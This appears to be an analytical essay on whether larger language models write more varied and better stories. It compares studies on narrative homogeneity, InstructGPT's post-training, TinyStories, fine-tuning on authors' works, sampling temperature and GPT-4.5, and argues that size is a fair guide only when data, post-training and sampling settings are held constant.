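*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) examines whole plots. The researchers took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with several human stories of 200 to 300 words, and had ten models write two stories per prompt. A judge read a reference story and two others, and chose the one whose narrative was closer to the reference. Human judges agreed with each other on 86% of 100 such comparisons. The researchers used automatic judges for the rest, and the best of these matched the human judges 82% of the time.

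For most of the larger models, when a comparison included a second story by the reference's author, the judge chose it 80–90% of the time. For human references, the judge chose another person's story only 31% of the time. Thennal and Hatzel concluded that greater scale and more post-training both push models toward the same generic narratives.

The researchers sorted the models into three groups: leading commercial models, open models of around 30 billion parameters, and versions of a 7B OLMo model at different stages of post-training. A human story was closer to another human story than to a model's story 7% of the time for the commercial group, 22% for the 30B group and 50% for the 7B group. This is indirect evidence about scale, because the groups also differ in developer, training text and post-training.

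The measure also depends on how typical a story is. Suppose each story is a point, and stories with more different plots are farther apart. If human stories scatter around an average with variance V, the average squared distance between two of them is 2V, but the average squared distance from the center to a human story is only V. If a model always wrote the most typical story, its stories would therefore be closer to most human stories than those are to one another. The commercial group's low figure suggests that its stories are typical, as the researchers say, but the 7B group's 50% may only mean that its stories are unlike anything people write.

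Thennal and Hatzel left out the 7B base model because it didn't write coherent stories or keep to the length limit, so they have no results for base models like GPT-3.

### The surprise in professional fiction

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) compared base models of different sizes with human fiction. Sui gave each model the beginning of a published short story and had it write the next sentence, then measured the model's average surprise at the author's real sentence and at its own. If a model's predictions matched the authors' habits perfectly, the two values would be equal on average and their ratio would be 1.

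A poor predictor can spread probability over too many words or too few. In the example of the keys, the model gives "theorem" a 5% probability, though people never write it there. The model's average surprisal is 0.97 nats on people's words and 1.14 on its own, for a ratio of 0.85. The ratio is below 1 because the model spreads probability too widely. A ratio above 1 means that the model's own writing is too predictable. The median ratios for stories from *The New Yorker* are listed below.

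| Model | Base | Post-trained | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7B | 2.18 | 3.01 | 38% |
| OLMo-2, 13B | 2.19 | 2.48 | 13% |
| OLMo-2, 32B | 2.15 | 2.32 | 8% |
| OLMo-3, 7B | 2.20 | 3.30 | 50% |
| OLMo-3, 32B | 2.15 | 2.99 | 39% |
| Gemma-3, 4B | 2.21 | 3.90 | 76% |
| Gemma-3, 12B | 2.15 | 3.29 | 53% |
| Gemma-3, 27B | 2.33 | 3.60 | 55% |

Human-written sentences were about twice as surprising to the base models as the models' own sentences, and this ratio barely changed with model size. Human text is generally less surprising to larger models, so the steady ratio suggests that their own sentences become more predictable at about the same rate. The gap between human and model sentences narrowed slightly with size on two other measures, perplexity and how strongly the earlier story determines the next sentence.

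Post-training widened the gap in all three families, but in OLMo-2 the increase was much smaller for larger models. In Gemma-3 the increase shrank between 4B and 12B and then leveled off. In NoveltyBench, by contrast, the larger post-trained models usually gave less varied answers. However, the two studies measure different things, since a model could write ten stories with the same plot but different, unpredictable wording.

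Surprising text isn't necessarily better. An AI judge of writing quality rated more surprising sentences only slightly higher, with average correlations of 0.07 for the professionals' text and 0.11 for the models'. Sui also set a high standard by comparing the models with professional writers. A base model trained mostly on web pages may be about as predictable as the average web writer and still be more predictable than writers for *The New Yorker*.

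### Programs and molecules

Two studies from 2026 found that variety fell with size in fields where a computer can check whether an answer works. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested post-trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on programming problems. Some problems combined two areas of programming, and others banned the obvious solution. The study measured novelty by how much a program differed from standard solutions. Larger models solved more problems, but their novelty fell or leveled off.

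This novelty figure is an average over all the programs, including those that fail. The 7B model solved only 9% of the combination problems and 4% of the ones with banned solutions, so nearly all of its measured novelty came from programs that don't work. Using this figure to compare model sizes has the same weakness as counting new word sequences in gibberish. The study's overall creativity score, which multiplies each program's novelty by its correctness, rose with model size.

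Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?*, avoided that problem. They asked models for molecules with a given property, such as the ability to pass from the blood into the brain. An answer counted only if it met the request, was absent from a reference collection of known molecules, and did not repeat another of the model's answers. The share of answers that met all three conditions fell from 0.394 for the 8B LLaMA3.1 model to 0.126 for the 70B, and from 0.556 to 0.205 for the same sizes of LLaMA3. The larger models produced valid molecules more reliably but repeated answers far more often.

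The molecule study, unlike the programming study, shows that a small model's greater variety can be useful. But it is weak evidence about prose, because a chemist gains nothing from a repeated molecule, while two stories with similar plots can both be worth reading. A molecule is also written as a short string of symbols, so a model that favors the most likely symbol at each step will soon repeat itself exactly, which is much less likely over a page of fiction. Tao and colleagues gave the models direct instructions through a commercial service, so these were probably chat versions with post-training.

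### Do better predictors vary less?

Wang and colleagues argue that novelty falls as models get larger because larger models fit the common patterns in their training text more closely and so concentrate on the most likely outputs, while smaller models are more erratic. This explanation conflicts with the earlier argument that a perfect predictor would reproduce all the variety of human writing.

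Both accounts predict that variety falls at first. A small model that gives too much probability to words nobody would write produces text that is too varied, and better predictions remove the excess. The accounts differ on whether variety keeps falling once it reaches the human level, so testing them requires comparing the models with human text as well as with each other. In the Pythia family, copying passed the human level at about 1 billion parameters and kept rising, which favors Wang and colleagues' account. But some of that rise came from boilerplate, and originality on creative tasks hardly changed between the two larger Pythia models. Sui's base models were too predictable at every size, but their predictability did not increase with size.

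The most relevant results come from base models, since GPT-3 is one. These were used in the studies of Pythia, GPT-Neo and OPT, the size comparisons by Padmakumar and colleagues, and half of Sui's measurements. Larger base models memorized more but showed no clear loss of originality in creative writing. The large drops in variety come from NoveltyBench and the molecule study, whose models were all or probably all post-trained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that variety falls because post-training often teaches a model to associate each prompt with a single highly rated answer, which wouldn't affect a base model.

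None of this guarantees that GPT-3 175B tells as wide a range of stories as the smaller models, because a narrow range of plots raises prediction loss only slightly. Suppose people respond to a prompt with 100 different plots, all equally often. A model that gives each plot equal probability has a loss of 4.6 nats on the choice of plot. A model that puts 90% of its probability on one plot and divides the rest equally among the other 99 has a loss of 6.8. The difference of 2.2 nats is large for a single choice, but over a 200-token story it adds only 0.011 nats per token, about an eighth of the expected gap between the 13B and 175B models. The 175B model could therefore predict human writing better than any of the others and still use the same plot nine times out of ten.

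## How much is due to size and how much to data, post-training and sampling

Post-training may explain much of the loss of variety in larger chatbots. It can also outweigh size in people's preferences. When OpenAI gave GPT-3 further training based on human feedback, people preferred the answers of a 1.3B model with this training to those of the original 175B model, which is about 135 times larger. Changes in training text or sampling settings can also outweigh a large difference in size.

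### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the new models InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion (presumably the 6.7B model) and 175 billion parameters, and trained each in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some of which they had written themselves and some of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
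2. The contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers that the models had written. The researchers used these rankings, which covered 33,000 prompts, to train a separate reward model that predicts which answer a person would prefer.
3. GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted its parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely.

The reward model gives a score r(x, y) to each answer y to a prompt x. As with the Bradley–Terry ratings in the MAUVE study, a larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer.

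The third step then maximizes the average of:

r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + γ ln π(z)

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the model from the first step, and z is a passage of GPT-3's original training text. The second term penalizes the model for moving too far from the first-step model's answers. The third keeps it good at predicting ordinary text. The constants β and γ weight these two terms.

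This training took little computation. The third step used 60 petaflop/s-days for the largest model, compared with 3,640 for its original training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argued that so little training can't teach a model much that is new, and mainly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

### Why people preferred the smaller model

Contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose prompts had not been used in training. Some of GPT-3's disadvantage came from how customers worded their requests, so the researchers also gave it a prefix with examples of good answers, which two of them had each spent an hour looking for. This lowered the preference for InstructGPT to 71%. The 1.3B InstructGPT still beat the 175B GPT-3 that had the prefix.

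The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training data, so they might have preferred InstructGPT because it was trained to match their taste. But a second group, who had supplied none, preferred it about as often. The result also held on prompts customers had written for the original GPT-3.

The 1.3B model's win doesn't show that it writes better prose. In one example, the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 175B responded with three more writing assignments, including one about a child with an imaginary friend. InstructGPT 175B wrote the story, although it has the frog cross the Roman Forum, which was not in Greece. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the difference between the models, but they did not select the answers. GPT-3's assignments were fluent and plausible as web text, since a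 list of writing exercises often continues with another exercise, but they did not provide the requested story.

The contractors were therefore judging whether a model did what the customer wanted, and the researchers had told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. Requests to generate text made up 46% of a sample of the prompts and brainstorming 11%, but the overall preference rates also cover summaries, factual questions and other tasks. If both models had continued the same story opening, the contractors might well have preferred the 175B GPT-3.

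### Size within each kind of training

Ouyang and colleagues published preference rates for each model size as graphs, without the underlying numbers. They also noted that on prompts written for the original GPT-3, InstructGPT did "slightly worse at larger model sizes", without making clear what it did worse than. Their scores on HellaSwag, the test of choosing a sensible ending, give a more exact comparison. These are the scores without worked examples:

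| Training | 1.3B | 6B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no post-training | 54.9% | 67.3% | 78.1% |
| Imitating the contractors' answers | 52.8% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, without the original training text | 50.7% | 64.6% | 74.3% |
| InstructGPT | 55.2% | 69.0% | 80.7% |

The larger model scores higher in every row. The 1.3B InstructGPT scores almost the same as the 1.3B GPT-3 and 23 points below the 175B GPT-3, even though people preferred its answers to the 175B model's. Human feedback changed how the small model responded to requests but had little effect on how well it picked sensible continuations. This supports OpenAI's view that post-training mainly brings out existing abilities.

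In the study of political messages, size also mattered among the open models that had the same post-training. With Google's LaMDA, however, post-training increased the share of sensible replies far more than extra size did.

Prediction loss can be misleading about post-trained models, because a model can get worse at predicting what a contractor would write while producing answers that contractors like more. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to imitate the contractors, its loss on answers it had not seen stopped improving after one pass through the data. They continued for 16 passes because people's ratings of the answers kept rising.

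The content of the post-training data matters as well as the amount. The researchers also trained the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0, which consist mostly of tasks with short, checkable answers. People preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time, although contractors had written answers to only a small fraction as many prompts for InstructGPT.

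### Coherent stories from very small models

Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, changed the training text instead, to find out whether small models write incoherently because they have too few parameters or because ordinary training text covers too much. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical 3- or 4-year-old understands, then trained small models on those stories alone.

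GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to repeat themselves even at high temperatures. To get more variety, Eldan and Li required each story to include a verb, a noun and an adjective picked at random from a list of about 1,500 words. They also asked for random features such as a plot twist or a bad ending.

TinyStories tested the models on about 50 story openings written for the purpose. Each model completed every opening ten times at a temperature of 1, and GPT-4 graded the completions out of 10 for grammar, consistency with the opening, and creativity. The table shows the results for the eight-layer TinyStories models, whose parameter counts are approximate, and for some older models trained on general text.

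| Model | Parameters | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 1M | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| TinyStories | 3M | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| TinyStories | 9M | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| TinyStories | 28M | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| TinyStories | 60M | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| GPT-Neo | 125M | 5.27 | 4.22 | 3.34 |
| GPT-2 | 125M | 5.40 | 4.32 | 3.70 |
| GPT-2 | 355M | 6.27 | 5.34 | 4.22 |
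| GPT-2 | 774M | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | not disclosed | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The TinyStories model with 3 million parameters beat a GPT-2 model more than 200 times its size on all three grades. In one story opening, Tom gives Jane a bowl of soup, and she tastes it and makes a face. In the continuation by GPT-2's 1.5B model, Tom says the soup must be "fresh like your daughter", and then Jane cries for more. In the continuation by the 28M TinyStories model, Jane says the soup is too bitter, and Tom apologizes and finds her some bread and cheese.

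The comparison favors the TinyStories models in two ways. The test uses the kind of story they were trained on, while GPT-2 was trained on web pages. GPT-4, the grader, had also helped write their training text, so it may have given them higher scores for sounding like GPT-4.

### What came first as the models grew

Within the TinyStories family, every grade in the table rises with model size, as expected for models trained on the same text, but the three qualities improved at different rates. Eldan and Li rescaled each grade so that the weakest model scored 0 and GPT-4 scored 1. On that scale, the 1M model scored 0.41 for grammar, 0.33 for creativity and 0.27 for consistency. Consistency rose the most between the 1M and 3M models, reaching 0.62. The 28M model scored 0.91 for grammar and 0.87 for consistency, but only 0.74 for creativity.

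This matches Gwern Branwen's argument that models learn grammar first and coherence later. The evidence on creativity is less clear. Eldan and Li inferred from the remaining gap to GPT-4 that creativity keeps improving with model and dataset size after grammar and consistency level off. But between their 28M and 60M models, creativity rose by 0.17 points, less than consistency (0.39) or grammar (0.28). The gap could also reflect GPT-4's far broader training or a bias toward its own style.

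The experiment shows that 125 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-3 model, are more than enough to write a coherent story if the vocabulary and subjects are simple. The smallest GPT-3 model was trained with the same number of parameters on news, software licenses, encyclopedia articles and much else, so size alone does not explain its incoherence. A larger model has more capacity for this material, so size should matter most when the training text is broad, as it was for all eight GPT-3 models.

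A model's depth and width also affected the results. A TinyStories model with about 21 million parameters but only one layer scored 7.47 for consistency, while the 9M model with eight layers scored 8.02, though their grammar grades were nearly equal. Eldan and Li concluded that the number of layers matters more for keeping track of a story, and width matters more for knowing facts. One layer is an extreme case, as every GPT-3 model has at least 12. But the 350M, 760M and 1.3B GPT-3 models all have 24 layers, so if the pattern holds at larger sizes, they may differ less in coherence than their parameter counts suggest.

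### Training on one author's books

Training a large model on new data can also change how readers judge its prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared graduates of leading American creative writing programs with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of these authors, one author at a time.

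The readers were 28 writers with the same kind of training as the human competitors and 516 college-educated members of the public. They compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which, then chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written.

The researchers reported most results as odds ratios, which can make a preference look stronger than it is. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the ratio of the odds of choosing it to the odds of choosing the human one is:

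OR = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

On writing quality, the trained writers' ratio for the models that had only a prompt was 0.13. This means they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, not that they preferred the human passages eightfold. The other figures for prompted models in this table come from the same conversion.

| Readers | Question | AI chosen, prompt only | AI chosen, after fine-tuning |
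|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| General public | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General public | Better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning turned the trained writers' clear preference for human prose into a modest preference for ChatGPT's. It left the number of parameters unchanged and cost a median of $81 per author, including text generation. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the first includes three models and the second only ChatGPT. But in an author-by-author comparison, fine-tuning raised the AI's share of the votes on quality for 24 of the 30 authors. Results were not noticeably better for authors with more published text.

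Part of the improvement came from removing habits such as clichés. The detector Pangram recognized 97% of the prompted passages as AI text but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. If post-training gave ChatGPT those habits, the model could already write better than its prompted output showed. The GPT-3 base models did not have this post-training, so fine-tuning might help them in a different way or by a different amount.

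Chakrabarty and colleagues asked about style and quality, but not originality. A model trained to sound like Atwood could produce excellent sentences that are less original than the ones it wrote before that training. The passages were also short, and the researchers acknowledged that models at the time could not keep a plot consistent over thousands of words.

### Temperature and creativity

Poor sampling settings can cancel a very large advantage in size, as when GPT-3 175B made more errors than GPT-2 XL because it was set to always choose the most likely token. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tested the common advice to raise the temperature for creative work, using one model, LLaMA 2-Chat 70B, and one prompt, "Write a story."

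They used seven temperatures from nearly 0 to 2. They generated a reference story by always choosing the most likely token, then up to five more stories at each temperature, 31 in all. At the lowest temperature, the model could produce only one story that differed from the reference. Thirty-six people read five stories each. On scales from 1 to 5, they rated how novel and typical each story was compared with the reference, how well its parts fitted together, and how hard it was to follow.

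Each one-point increase in temperature raised novelty by 0.31 points and difficulty by 0.24, so going from 0 to 2 would make a story about 0.6 points more novel and 0.5 points harder to follow. Temperature had no clear effect on the other two ratings. In a computer comparison of 100 stories at each temperature, the ranges of stories overlapped heavily. A higher temperature made unusual stories more likely to appear in a small sample, but it did not enable the model to write new kinds of stories.

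These are weak effects from a small study. The standard errors were 0.14 for novelty and 0.12 for difficulty, so both results only just reached statistical significance, and the readers agreed little about novelty. The model also drew only from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, which prevented the worst nonsense at high temperatures.

Temperature probably matters more for the original GPT-3 models, which have no post-training to concentrate their predictions on a few good answers. Ouyang and colleagues generated their printed examples at a temperature of 1 for InstructGPT but 0.7 for GPT-3, because GPT-3 did poorly at high temperatures. Neither study tested whether the best temperature depends on a model's size. If it does, a single setting could favor some of the eight GPT-3 models over others.

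### GPT-4.5 and the return to larger models

OpenAI later presented GPT-4.5 as evidence that more pretraining still improves writing. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes it as OpenAI's largest model for chat, without giving a parameter count, and says that it has stronger "aesthetic intuition and creativity". Testers preferred its answers to those of GPT-4o on 63.2% of professional queries, 57.0% of everyday ones and 56.8% of creative ones, so they still preferred GPT-4o's answers on about 43% of creative queries. (The category names come from DeepBenchmark's *GPT-4.5*.)

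These figures can't isolate the effect of size. OpenAI said it had increased both computation and data and improved the model's architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) also reports that new post-training methods, which used data derived from smaller models, improved the model's grasp of nuance and its conversation. Those improvements could easily affect which of two poems or stories a tester prefers.

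Outside evidence was mixed. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that GPT-4.5 had used ten times as much pretraining computation as GPT-4. Karpathy found everything "a little bit better", but not in ways that were easy to point to. In his informal public poll, voters preferred the older model's answers in four of five rounds. In *On GPT-4.5*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the voters on all but one round, but thought both answers were bad in three rounds.

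Five rounds are too few to show that the older model wrote better. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous answers, GPT-4.5 did well in creative writing and other categories, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*. xAI's Grok-3 was tied for first place in creative writing.

### Progress without better prediction

By 2026, about half of the progress in open models was coming from something other than better prediction. Ivanov estimated this from 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score based on many tests, and fits a simple equation:

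capability = a + b × ln(perplexity of the base model) + c × release date

The last term measures how much better models become over time when their base models predict text equally well. It came to 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models were improving. Better post-training and longer reasoning are the most likely causes.

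The index measures general ability, not writing, so the 52% can't be applied directly to stories. But the figure suggests how much two chatbots built on equally good predictors can differ if one has a year's worth of better post-training.

### When size is a fair guide

None of these experiments overturns the ranking of the eight GPT-3 base models, because each changes something that OpenAI kept the same across the family. When only size varied, larger models generally did better, for example on HellaSwag within each kind of post-training and in GPT-4's grades for the eight-layer TinyStories models. Size is a fair guide to text quality, or at least to coherence, when models share the same training data, kind of training and sampling settings.

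To isolate the effect of size, a comparison needs models trained on the same amount of text from the same sources. Chinchilla predicted text better than a model four times its size because it had trained on far more text. Davinci and curie, two of the base models that OpenAI sold, had the same training data and no post-training, so comparing them at the same sampling settings is fair. After OpenAI made InstructGPT models the default in its API in January 2022, a customer could easily have got a more useful story from a small one than from davinci, because the InstructGPT models had post-training.

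Matching the sampling settings fairly is hard because filtering out unlikely tokens tends to help weak models more. Top-p sampling raised the MAUVE score of the smallest GPT-2 model by 0.29 and that of the largest by 0.06. Identical settings are better for testing which model has learned more about writing, but a person choosing a model to write with is better served by comparing each at its best settings. The larger model could do better in both comparisons, though its lead would probably be smaller when each model uses its best settings.

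The effects of size, data and post-training also can't be expressed as fixed shares of the total, because each depends on the others. InstructGPT's training raised the HellaSwag score by 0.3 points for the 1.3B model and by 2.6 points for the 175B model. The effect of size depends on what the model has to learn. Going from 1 million to 3 million parameters improved consistency more for models trained on simple children's stories than going from 125 million to 774 million did for models trained on web pages.
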